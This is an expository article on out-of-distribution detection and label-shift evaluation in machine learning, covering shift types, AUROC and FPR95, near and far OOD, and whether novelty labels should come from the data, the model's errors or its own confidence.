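# Out-of-distribution benchmarks and label-shift protocols for measuring novelty in machine-learning evaluation

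## Kinds of distribution shift and how detection is scored

Machine-learning researchers usually test a classifier on examples from the same source as its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark uses inputs from a different source to test how the classifier handles novelty. A label-shift protocol keeps the kinds of input the same but changes how often each class appears. Both measure novelty relative to a reference dataset, usually the training set. Inputs from the reference distribution are called in-distribution (ID).

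Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of cats and dogs, half of each. After its release, one user uploads a photograph of a frog, and another uploads a cartoon of a cat. Then a dog shelter starts sending in its pictures, and nine in ten images now show dogs. In all three cases, the test data no longer match the training data, but each mismatch is different and calls for a different response.

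### What changes and what stays fixed

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of each pair of image and label, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The joint distribution of images x and labels y can be factored as p(y)p(x|y), which corresponds to picking a class and then an image of that class, or as p(x)p(y|x), which corresponds to picking an image and then its label. The standard shifts change one factor in a product and keep the other fixed.

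In **covariate shift**, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. The cartoon cat is an example, because the training set contained no drawings but the correct label for a drawing of a cat is still "cat". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

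In **label shift**, also known as prior probability shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. The shelter has raised the share of dogs from 50% to 90%, but each dog still looks like the dogs in the training set. The assumption suits problems where the label causes the input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a disease may become more common but still cause the same symptoms.

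Holding p(x|y) still does not hold p(y|x) still. If q stands for the new distribution, Bayes' rule gives

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · q(y)/p(y)

Suppose a blurred picture had a 20% chance of being a dog under the even mix, or odds of 1 to 4. The new mix multiplies those odds by (0.9/0.5)/(0.1/0.5) = 9, so they become 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. The best guess changes from cat to dog, although the picture is the same. If a photograph is sharp enough that its label is certain, the new mix doesn't change the label's probability. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that the assumptions of label shift and covariate shift can both hold in that case.

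In **new-class shift**, test inputs belong to classes that the reference dataset lacks. For example, if cat and dog are the known classes, frog is an unseen class with p(frog) = 0. This shift needs its own name, even though it could be called an extreme change in p(y), because reweighting the old answers with the formula above would mean dividing by zero. A stream may also combine a changed class mix with an unseen class, which is called open-set label shift.

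*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists one more main type, concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes. For example, if the classifier's owner decides that wolves now count as dogs, the correct label for wolf images changes even though the images are the same.

### Conflicting uses of "OOD" and "semantic shift"

Papers disagree about which of the three cases count as OOD. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) counts any difference in the joint distribution, so all three qualify. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark suite covering some 40 detection methods, counts only the frog and treats the cartoon cat as ID because its label is known. That choice is hard to reconcile with the paper's formal definition, which classes a distribution as OOD when nearly all its probability lies where the reference distribution has almost none. A folder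 of cartoon cats meets that condition if the training set held only photographs.

"Semantic shift" is used even less consistently. *OODBench* (2026) reserves it for cases where the training and test label sets do not overlap, which fits the frog. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it as a change in P(Y), which taken literally also covers the dog shelter, though their text requires OOD labels that do not overlap with the training labels. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X). Hodge and colleagues use it as an umbrella term for label shift and concept shift, and illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class. In a table in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a nuisance mechanism changes under semantic shift while the task stays stable, which is closer to the cartoon cat than to the frog. The complaint in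 *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) that the term's scope "remains poorly defined" seems fair.

From here on, we use "OOD" to mean only that inputs come from a different distribution than a stated reference dataset, and we say how they differ each time we use the term. We also use "new-class shift" instead of "semantic shift". Whether the data or the tested model should determine what counts as novel is a separate dispute.

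### Detecting a shift and performing well under it

A cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label for a frog, so it should flag the image as unfamiliar and not label it. OOD detection tests whether it does. The cartoon cat does have a correct label, and a classifier that assigns it has generalised to the new style. Researchers call this OOD generalisation and measure it with ordinary accuracy. The classifier should also label the shelter's pictures, preferably taking into account the new proportions of cats and dogs.

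A detector that flags the cartoon has therefore usually made a mistake. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification as an exception, since a hospital may want predictions only for images just like the training data. But Zhao notes that a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner may be very accurate on the images it accepts and still accept too few. So an evaluator has to say beforehand whether a detector should accept or reject a known class in a new style, because readers can't infer that choice from the scores alone.

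### From a detection score to AUROC and FPR95

A detector assigns each input a detection score and compares it with a threshold. Here a high score means the input is familiar, so inputs that score at or above the threshold pass.

The simplest such score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). For each class k the classifier computes a raw value z_k, known as a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

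p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),  MSP = max_k p_k

If the classifier gives the frog image logits of 2 for dog and 1 for cat, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.73. With two classes, the MSP can never drop below 0.5, because the softmax divides all the probability between them and has no option for "neither". As a literal measure of confidence, the MSP can be far too high. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an average MSP of 91% for a handwritten-digit classifier given random noise. But detection only requires that unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than familiar ones.

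Suppose four pet photographs get MSPs of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two frogs get 0.80 and 0.55.

**AUROC** is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. In the example, the pet scores higher than the frog in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

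**FPR95** is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only four pets, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be lowered to 0.60. The detector then also accepts one of the two frogs, giving an FPR95 of 50%.

AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used crops from another photograph collection, Tiny ImageNet, as the OOD inputs. MSP reached an AUROC of 95.3%, but its FPR95 was 34.7%. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and the OOD inputs were Gaussian noise, the AUROC was 81.8% and the FPR95 was 95.4%, so the detector was no better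 than chance at that threshold.

Plain accuracy is misleading when out-of-distribution inputs are rare. If a pet classifier receives 95 pets and 5 frogs, a detector that accepts every input is right 95% of the time but catches none of the frogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel used AUROC for this reason.

FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their threshold must catch 95% of the frogs, and the false positives are pets that the detector rejects. In the example, that means rejecting everything up to 0.80, including one pet in four, so the same six scores give an FPR95 of 25% instead of 50%. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers in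 this field cite one another while switching between the two versions without saying so. FPR95 below always uses ID inputs as the positive class. AUROC is the same either way.

### Near and far OOD

Some unseen classes are harder to detect than others because they look more like the training data. A frog photographed in a garden is, like the training pictures, an animal in natural light in front of grass, while a scanned handwritten digit shares almost nothing with them. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, classifies datasets as near-OOD if they differ from the reference only by new-class shift, and as far-OOD if they also have an obvious covariate shift. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and the handwritten digits of MNIST are far-OOD.

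Other papers use different criteria for how close OOD data is to ID data. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) measures the distance between class names in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree. Mukhoti (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, calls for near-OOD images that look like ID images but differ in meaning. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) considers an even closer case, "adjacent" OOD, where known and unseen classes may be two expressions on the same face.

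The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD data matters because detection has improved much more on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, a set of 1,000 everyday classes, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC for MSP of 85.2% on far-OOD data and 76.0% on near-OOD data. ASH, a 2023 method applied to an already trained classifier, reached 95.7% on far-OOD data but only 78.2% on near-OOD data. Averaging the two scores would obscure how little detection improved on near-OOD data, which is harder.

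Near-OOD datasets are not always harder to detect than far-OOD ones. With CIFAR-100 as the reference, MSP did slightly better on the near-OOD group (80.3%) than on the far-OOD group (77.8%). For ImageNet, whose classes are too varied to sort by meaning, Zhang and colleagues assigned datasets to the two groups by how well existing detectors did on them, so part of the gap between the groups results from how they were chosen.

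They also added corrupted pictures, renditions in other styles and a newly collected set of photographs, all of known classes, to the ordinary ImageNet test images that the detector should accept. They left the near-OOD images unchanged. The AUROC of MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. In the running example, the detector was confusing the cartoon cat with the frog, which a benchmark without cartoons would not have revealed.

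### Where the field came from

Statisticians were looking for unusual data points long before deep learning. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the rest, but object that "markedly" still has to be quantified. Engineers who monitored machinery had many records of normal operation but very few of faults. According to *A Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot*, a common solution was to train a network on the normal data and treat departures from it as novel. By 2003 there was enough of this work for Markou and Singh to publish a two-part review, with one part on statistical methods and one on neural networks.

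A second line of research, on dataset shift, studied how to keep predicting after the data had changed. *Online Label Shift* (2023) cites work on label shift from 2002 onwards and credits Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) with connecting the two main shifts to the direction of cause and effect. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) showed how to estimate the new class proportions from the outputs of almost any classifier, even an inaccurate one.

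The deep-learning line began with the MSP baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. They proposed standard datasets and metrics for OOD detection and for failure detection, which means flagging the inputs a particular model gets wrong. MSP separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. Its AUROC was only 61% when it was used with a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text to separate newspaper words from blog words, a shift that changes the style but not the tags.

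Several neighbouring fields now share these methods, and the surveys try to distinguish them. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, sensory anomaly detection would flag the cartoon cat, just as it would flag a scratched product. Novelty detection would flag the frog but need not tell cats from dogs, while open-set recognition must do both tasks. Outlier detection has no separate training phase and searches a single dataset for items that do not fit. Salehi and colleagues instead distinguish anomaly detection from novelty detection by whether the training data may already contain some abnormal samples, but concede that the literature uses the two names interchangeably.

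Yang and colleagues treat OOD detection as the same problem as open-set recognition, but the benchmarks are usually built differently. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for example training on six digits and holding out the other four, while OOD researchers usually add a second dataset. Splitting one dataset keeps the camera and style constant, but the test is small and has few classes. Adding a second dataset allows a larger test, but its images may differ in style as well as class, so a detector can score well by responding to a change of camera rather than to new classes.

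## Who decides that an input is novel: the data or the model

To score a detector, an evaluator needs every test input marked as novel or familiar. A frog sent to a cat-and-dog classifier, for example, seems obviously novel. Researchers use three different rules to mark inputs, and these rules give conflicting answers even for ordinary photographs.

Under one rule that uses only the data, an image is novel if its true class is missing from the training label set, so the frog is novel whatever label the classifier gives it. For other shifts, an evaluator can mark images as novel because they are drawings or photos taken at night. These definitions of novelty are external because they depend on classes, dates, sources or sampling, not on the tested model's output.

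Another rule marks an input as novel whenever the classifier's answer differs from the true label. The frog still counts, because neither "cat" nor "dog" can be right. The cartoon cat counts only if the classifier calls it a dog. An ordinary photograph of a dog also counts if the classifier calls it a cat.

The remaining rule uses an internal signal, a quantity the evaluator reads from the tested model, such as its confidence or the distance between an image's features and those of the training images. An image counts as novel if the confidence is low or the distance is large, and the evaluator doesn't need to know its true class.

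Suppose that a confidence below 0.70 counts as low. Four pictures are enough to separate the rules:

| Picture and the classifier's answer | Key from true classes | Key from errors | Key from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog, labelled "dog" at 0.92 | Novel | Novel | Familiar |
| Cartoon cat, labelled "cat" at 0.65 | Familiar | Familiar | Novel |
| Cartoon cat, labelled "dog" at 0.90 | Familiar | Novel | Familiar |
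| Ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" at 0.60 | Familiar | Novel | Novel |

### Why a key based on confidence is circular

Take a classifier trained on cats, dogs and rabbits, so that its MSP can fall below 0.5. An evaluator gives it photographs of five pets and five frogs and records its confidence in each answer:

- Known classes: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.55
- Unseen class: 0.92, 0.85, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40

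With a key based on true classes, there are 25 pairs of one pet and one frog. The pet at 0.95 scores higher than all five frogs, the pet at 0.90 higher than four, and the other three pets higher than three each. The pet therefore scores higher in 18 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.72. The detector is better than chance but not very good, since two of the four most confident answers are about frogs.

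If the evaluator ignores the true classes and calls the five least confident images novel, the "novel" group contains two pets, at 0.60 and 0.55, and three frogs. The frogs at 0.92 and 0.85 count as familiar. Every "familiar" image has a higher confidence than every "novel" one, so the AUROC is 1.0.

The AUROC had to be 1.0 because the evaluator sorted the images by confidence, cut the list in half, and then measured whether confidence separates the halves. Barring ties, a classifier with random confidences would also get 1.0. So would one that was more confident about every frog than about any pet, although its AUROC against the true classes would be 0.

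This makes the mistake fairly easy to catch. An evaluator can replace the trained classifier with a much worse one and rebuild the key by the same procedure. If the AUROC stays at 1.0, the key comes from the score it is supposed to check.

An evaluation can also be circular when the novelty labels and the detector use different scores. An evaluator might use feature distance to decide which images are novel, then test MSP against those labels. A perfect score is no longer guaranteed, but the AUROC still measures how well two scores from the same network agree. If the network represents a frog much as it represents a dog, the frog may get a small distance and a high confidence. The evaluator would then label the frog familiar and count the detector as correct for accepting it.

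There is a second cost, which is that each model gets its own test. Suppose another classifier, trained on the same pets, gives the same ten photographs these confidences:

- Known classes: 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.84, 0.70
- Unseen class: 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40

Against the true classes, the second classifier ranks 24 of 25 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.96, so it is much better than the first at separating pets from frogs. With labels based on its own confidence, it scores 1.0 and ties with the first classifier. But the two were tested on different labels, because the "novel" group contained two pets and three frogs for the first classifier and one pet and four frogs for the second.

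A fixed confidence threshold doesn't help. If an image counts as novel whenever a classifier's confidence is below 65%, the first classifier has five novel images and the second has four. An overconfident classifier whose confidence never falls below 65% would have none.

An aviation experiment suggests how far such a key can differ from the data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find the runway in pictures taken during landing. One of their monitors records the range of internal feature values that accompany correct detections in training, and flags any picture whose values fall outside that range. They built it to catch the network's errors and scored it against those errors, so their evaluation is not circular. Under the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 82% of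 the pictures, while the monitor flagged only 13%, compared with 11% of the clean pictures. An evaluator who used this monitor to define novelty would therefore have listed 87% of the noisiest pictures as familiar.

### The view that novelty depends on the agent

Some researchers define novelty relative to the model. Mazumder and Liu (2022), in *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, write that "Novelty is an agent-specific concept". Their example is a hotel robot that recognises a guest called John and greets him by name. When David arrives for the first time, the robot should notice that he is new, ask for his name, and take some pictures to learn from. Another robot might have met David before, in which case he would not be new to it.

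Their definition compares the input with each of the k classes in the training data:

μ(h(x), h(D)) = min over i of μ(h(x), h(D_i)),  i = 1, …, k

h(x) is the agent's internal representation of the input x, D_i is the training data for class i, and μ is a novelty score, such as the distance from the average of a class. An input is novel if its score reaches a threshold γ, and can then receive a new class label.

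The hotel example is persuasive, but the formula doesn't follow from it. David is new because he has never stayed at the hotel, which the guest register alone could show. The formula depends instead on how the robot's network represents his face. If he looks a lot like John, the distance is small and the formula classifies David as familiar, even though the robot greets him by the wrong name. Two robots with the same register but different networks could therefore classify the same guest differently.

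Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, avoid this problem by keeping a separate record of everything the agent has encountered. They stress that the record is external to the agent and does not depend on what the agent remembers. A state of the world w′ is a world novelty if it differs enough from every state w in the record E:

min over w in E of D(w, w′) > δ

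The dissimilarity measure D and the threshold δ depend on the task. Agent novelty is separate and occurs when the agent fails to match an input to anything it recognises. Boult and colleagues can therefore name the cases where agent novelty differs from novelty as measured by D and δ. If the robot greets David as John, the novelty is "ignored". If it treats John as a stranger because he is wearing a new hat, the novelty is "faux". Neither category would make sense if novelty depended only on what the agent recognised.

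"Agent-specific" can mean that novelty depends on the agent's history or that it depends on the agent's reaction. Novelty does depend on the agent's history, and this causes no circularity because an evaluator can look up the history. Making novelty depend on the agent's reaction does cause circularity.

Comparisons become harder even if novelty depends only on an agent's history. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, point out that two agents face the same novelty only if they have had identical experiences. They instead define novelty as a difference between two environments, such as a change in the rules by which an environment works or in how it generates starting situations and goals. They grant that the agent's point of view is useful for finding out how prepared a particular agent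 is. Two classifiers trained on the same dataset have the same history, so the two definitions don't conflict for them. Comparing models with different or unknown training data requires other methods.

Both approaches appeared in work on SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to *NovPhy* (2023), which describes a testbed for physical reasoning, the programme defined novelty as a situation that violates assumptions in an agent's model of the world. Some of those assumptions may be implicit, and an evaluator probably could not list a neural network's implicit assumptions without running it. Molineaux and colleagues later formalised the programme's levels of novelty in terms of the environment.

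A working monitor can still use internal signals, including MSP. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the model's internal representation lacks the features on which its output layer normally relies. An aircraft in flight has no true labels, so its monitor has to use whatever signals it can get. The evaluation becomes circular only when the evaluator also uses such a signal to decide which inputs count as novel.

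### The case for using the model's errors

The more serious challenge to external definitions comes from researchers who use true labels but want to drop the question of novelty. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the purpose of a monitor, in a self-driving car for example, is to stop wrong outputs before they cause harm. In their view, OOD detection is a stand-in for that task, and researchers adopted it because they expected a network to do well on data like its training set and badly on everything else.

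For a model f and a function Ω that gives the true answer for each input, they define the model's scope as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor accepts every input inside the scope and rejects every input outside it. Guérin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope detection, which is failure detection under another name. (The 2026 landing paper uses almost the same phrase for its rule about missing features, so readers need to check which one an author means.)

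Guérin and colleagues argue that nobody can say objectively where in-distribution data ends. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The network still classifies most images correctly at the first step, so it isn't clear whether those images should count as OOD. Even unaltered test images may not be in-distribution. The paper cites a finding that in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, a new image almost never lies between the training images, so a network almost always has to extrapolate. They conclude that, strictly speaking, only the training images are certain to be in-distribution.

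They also argue that good OOD results can mislead people about safety. To test this, they paired each of three reference datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers) with nine OOD sets. Three contained unseen classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Combining the 27 OOD sets with two network architectures gave 54 test scenarios, and they ran six monitors on each.

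Before comparing the real monitors, they simulated a perfect one, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. For unseen classes, the median share caught was below 93%, so in most cases the perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the errors. When the shift was a change of appearance or an attack, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

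The 7% figure depends on the classifier's accuracy and the proportion of OOD images in the test, so it isn't a general error rate for OOD detection. When the OOD images all come from unseen classes, a perfect detector can miss only known-class images that the classifier mislabels. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pets, of which the classifier mislabels 80, and 1,000 frogs. The detector catches 1,000 of 1,080 errors, or 92.6%. With 4,000 frogs, the same detector and classifier would catch 98%. The figure still establishes Guérin and colleagues' point that a perfect OOD score doesn't make a system safe.

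Their comparison of the six real monitors is stronger evidence. They tested each pair across the 54 scenarios to see whether one monitor was consistently better. The results depended on whether the monitors were scored on catching errors or catching OOD images. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the feature values of the training data, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching OOD images. An engineer who chose an error monitor by its OOD score could easily choose the wrong one. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, from 2026, cites several later studies as evidence that methods tuned for OOD detection generally do worse at failure detection.

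Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use the same criterion to decide whether a detector should accept the cartoon cat. They give each test image a label z, which is +1 if f(x) = y and −1 otherwise. The detector should accept the images labeled +1 and reject the rest. Frogs always get −1, but a cartoon cat's label depends on whether the classifier recognizes it as a cat.

Averly and Chao's results show why a rule that accepts or rejects every image in an unusual style works badly. They compared a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, with a version trained using CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with text. On a set of known classes in unusual styles, the standard network labelled 36.2% of the images correctly and the CLIP version 60.6%. With the MSP threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the detector accepted 71.6% of the stylised images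 for the standard network and 92.3% for the CLIP version. If the detector is supposed to reject every stylised image, these acceptances all count as errors, and the network that classifies the images better gets the worse score. Accepting every stylised image would also be wrong, because the CLIP version still mislabels 39.4% of them.

The criterion also changes the threshold. Averly and Chao set it to accept 95% of the ID images that the model classifies correctly, rather than 95% of all ID images. Correctly classified images tend to have higher scores, so the threshold could rise. All five detectors tested then accepted fewer images of unseen classes, with MSP improving the most.

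In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that the stated aim of many papers on OOD detection is to catch a classifier's failures, but the papers test against what Jaeger and colleagues call an "external, i.e. classifier-agnostic" outlier label. They accept such a label for anomaly detection where there is no classification task. If there is a classifier, they want the label to be based on its errors.

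They recommend scoring with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The evaluator accepts only the most confident answers, records the error rate among them, and then lowers the threshold step by step until every answer passes. AURC is the average of those error rates, so lower is better. In the first ten-image example, one of the three most confident answers is for a frog, so the error rate among those three is at least a third.

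Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from several research fields on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes, and unseen classes. No method from the literature beat plain maximum softmax probability (MSP) across the whole range. The results for maximum logit, which scores an image by its largest logit, depended heavily on the test. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, its area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) was worse than MSP's on ordinary images (0.088 against 0.070) and corrupted images (0.312 against 0.289), but better when Tiny ImageNet supplied unseen classes (0.270 against 0.321). Researchers who tested only the unseen classes would have recommended maximum logit, and their readers might have used it to catch every kind of error.

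### What a key based on errors measures

These results make a good case for failure detection. They do not make errors a definition of novelty.

An error-based key is not circular, because what counts as an error depends on the true labels. A detector can therefore do badly on this test, which is impossible when the key is made from its own scores. Suppose the first classifier in the ten-image example labels four of the five pets correctly and gets the one at 0.60 wrong. The key then marks six errors, the five frogs and that pet. If each of the four correct answers is paired with each error, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 18 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The confident mistakes about frogs lower the score, as they should.

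The key measures reliability, which changes whenever the model does. If someone retrains the classifier on the same photographs and it now correctly identifies a pet it previously got wrong, that picture moves off the "reject" side of the key, even though the picture itself hasn't changed. In Averly and Chao's comparison, 63.8% of the stylised images fell on the "reject" side for the standard network and 39.4% for the CLIP version, so switching networks moved at least 24 in every 100 images from one side to the other.

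A model can also make errors on inputs that are not novel. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used mislabels 127 of the 50,000 images in its own training set. Those images are outside the model's scope, so it makes sense for a monitor to reject them. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving such images out when fitting Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%. But they do not call these images novel, and it would be odd to do so when the network has trained on them many times.

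A change in the environment can also leave an agent's performance intact. Boult and colleagues experimented with CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. When they changed the strength of gravity, within wide limits, a near-optimal agent did just as well as before, although it still calculated with the old value. A steady sideways force, by contrast, made it perform worse. An error-based key would exclude the change in gravity from the test, but a researcher who wants to know whether agents notice changes in their world needs to include it.

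Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that different test sets also make scores harder to compare. Some confidence methods change the classifier's training, and so change which answers it gets wrong. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to spot, which may raise its AUROC for catching errors. In one case they found, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than a rival that averages many randomised runs of the network, but the rival made the classifier more accurate. AURC, which takes both effects into account, favoured the rival on CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073).

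AURC is a sensible way to choose between complete systems. Its drawback as a measure of novelty is that a classifier can improve its score just by labelling ordinary pets better, without treating frogs any differently. Jaeger and colleagues seem to recognise this. When they test on unseen classes, they remove the known-class images that the classifier gets wrong, because these would dilute the focus on new classes. The images left to reject are the ones that a key based on true classes would mark as novel.

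An evaluator can separate novelty from error by computing three AUROCs instead of one, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) do in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. In the ten-image example, the correctly labelled pets score higher than the frogs in 15 of 20 pairs (an AUROC of 0.75), the mislabelled pet scores higher than three of the five frogs (0.60), and the correctly labelled pets score higher than the mislabelled one in three of four pairs (0.75). If a detector separates frogs only from the correctly labelled pets, it may be responding to likely errors and not to the new class. One mislabelled pet is far too few to tell which, but a large test set will usually contain enough.

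Krumpl and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that reducing a model's errors will make it better at detecting novel inputs. They ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet by different methods, using eight test sets of unseen classes and artificial images. Up to the accuracy of the standard version, about 76%, more accurate networks tended to be better at OOD detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, newer training methods had reduced errors without making unseen classes easier to detect, and the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08.

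### What an independent key requires

In a test of novelty, the evaluator must label each image as novel or familiar before running the tested model, so that the model's outputs cannot affect the labels. A simple check is to replace the model with another trained on the same data and confirm that the labels stay exactly the same.

The criterion for calling an input out-of-distribution (OOD) must be based on the data and set before the evaluator sees the model's results. An evaluator who looked at the results first could try several levels of brightness and declare that OOD begins wherever the detector starts to do well. That criterion would refer only to the images, but the evaluator would have used the model's scores to choose it.

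Even when novelty is defined independently of the model, it is relative to a reference. A frog is novel relative to a dataset of cats and dogs, but not if that dataset gains a frog class. The evaluator therefore has to name the reference, which need not be the training set. Dario and colleagues also specified the conditions in which their runway system should work, including the aircraft's position and angle. Only 64% of the training images were within the position and angle limits, so an image could be familiar relative to the training set but outside the system's intended use. They removed the other 36% before training.

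Independence does not require a natural border between familiar and novel. The border is subjective for changes such as brightness, as Guérin and colleagues say, but a line drawn by convention is the same for every model, so even an arbitrary line can support a fair comparison. The evaluator can also avoid drawing a line by reporting results at each level of brightness, much as Guérin and colleagues did with accuracy. They say the problem is better defined for unseen classes. People still have to judge or leave out hard cases, such as an image so damaged that nobody can tell whether it still shows a dog.

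The detector, unlike the key, may use the model's internals. Dario and colleagues would reserve the name "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input and its metadata, because an alarm from inside the model could mean either that the data are unusual or that the model made an error on normal data. This distinction is useful when engineers need to know what set off an alarm. A benchmark doesn't need it, because an independent key will show whether a detector responds to novelty, whatever signals it uses.

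### Which criterion suits which purpose

An evaluator needs an external definition of novelty to find out how models respond to new classes or conditions, or to compare several models on the same novelty. Errors are the better criterion for deciding whether a particular system's answers are safe to act on, and the test should include ordinary images as well as unusual ones. A model's internal signals are useful while the system is running, when nobody has the true labels. They can trigger a warning or flag images for a person to check, but they can't show whether the warning was correct.

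The choice can change whether a monitor looks effective. Besides the monitor based on internal features, Dario and colleagues built one that checks only four properties of the picture, including brightness and the amount of edges. It rejected 99.8% of pictures with light random noise and 19% of clean ones. That is an impressive result if noisy pictures count as novel. But the runway network made errors on only 32% of the noisy pictures, so if the aim was to catch errors, about two-thirds of the monitor's rejections of those pictures were unnecessary.

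*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports a similar result for recordings of electrical activity in the brain. MSP separated ID from OOD recordings poorly but was a good guide to how well the classifier performed, except at the very highest confidences. A generative method, which had no access to the classifier, was excellent at finding OOD recordings but was little help in predicting the classifier's performance on most ID recordings. A benchmark would therefore have picked the generative method if it scored methods on finding OOD recordings, and MSP if it scored them on predicting the classifier's performance.

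Deployed systems must handle both unseen classes and ordinary mistakes, but *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues that current metrics mostly treat them separately. Evaluators can at least report both results from the same experiment. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that the two approaches use the same datasets, so switching between them only requires changing the labels that the monitor has to predict.

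Engineers can also combine monitors. Dario and colleagues checked each clean test picture against the intended operating conditions, then against the four image properties, and finally against the network's internal features. Undetected errors fell from 20.2% of pictures to 10.5%. But the three monitors together also rejected pictures that the network had handled correctly. These made up 31.1% of all pictures, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system.

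## What a model's own confidence and features measure instead

A detector that reads a cat-and-dog classifier's confidence or features can flag a frog only if the frog affects those signals differently from a cat or dog. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because the classifier learns whatever features distinguish cats from dogs, and a frog may share some of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, conclude that most detectors measure the wrong quantity. OOD detection should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Scores based on logits, such as MSP, instead measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label fits. Scores based on features measure how far an input's representation is from those of the training images.

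### Doubt about the label

A photograph of a cat and a dog side by side may get a probability of 0.5 for each label, although both animals are familiar. A photograph of a frog, which is unfamiliar, may get 0.95 for "dog". Maximum softmax probability (MSP) then ranks the frog photograph as the more familiar one.

Li and colleagues found both errors in real networks. For the first, they used ImageNet-1K pictures that human annotators had given more than one label. Networks trained on ImageNet-1K were less confident about these than about other ImageNet pictures. Logit scores separated the multi-label pictures from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from unseen classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

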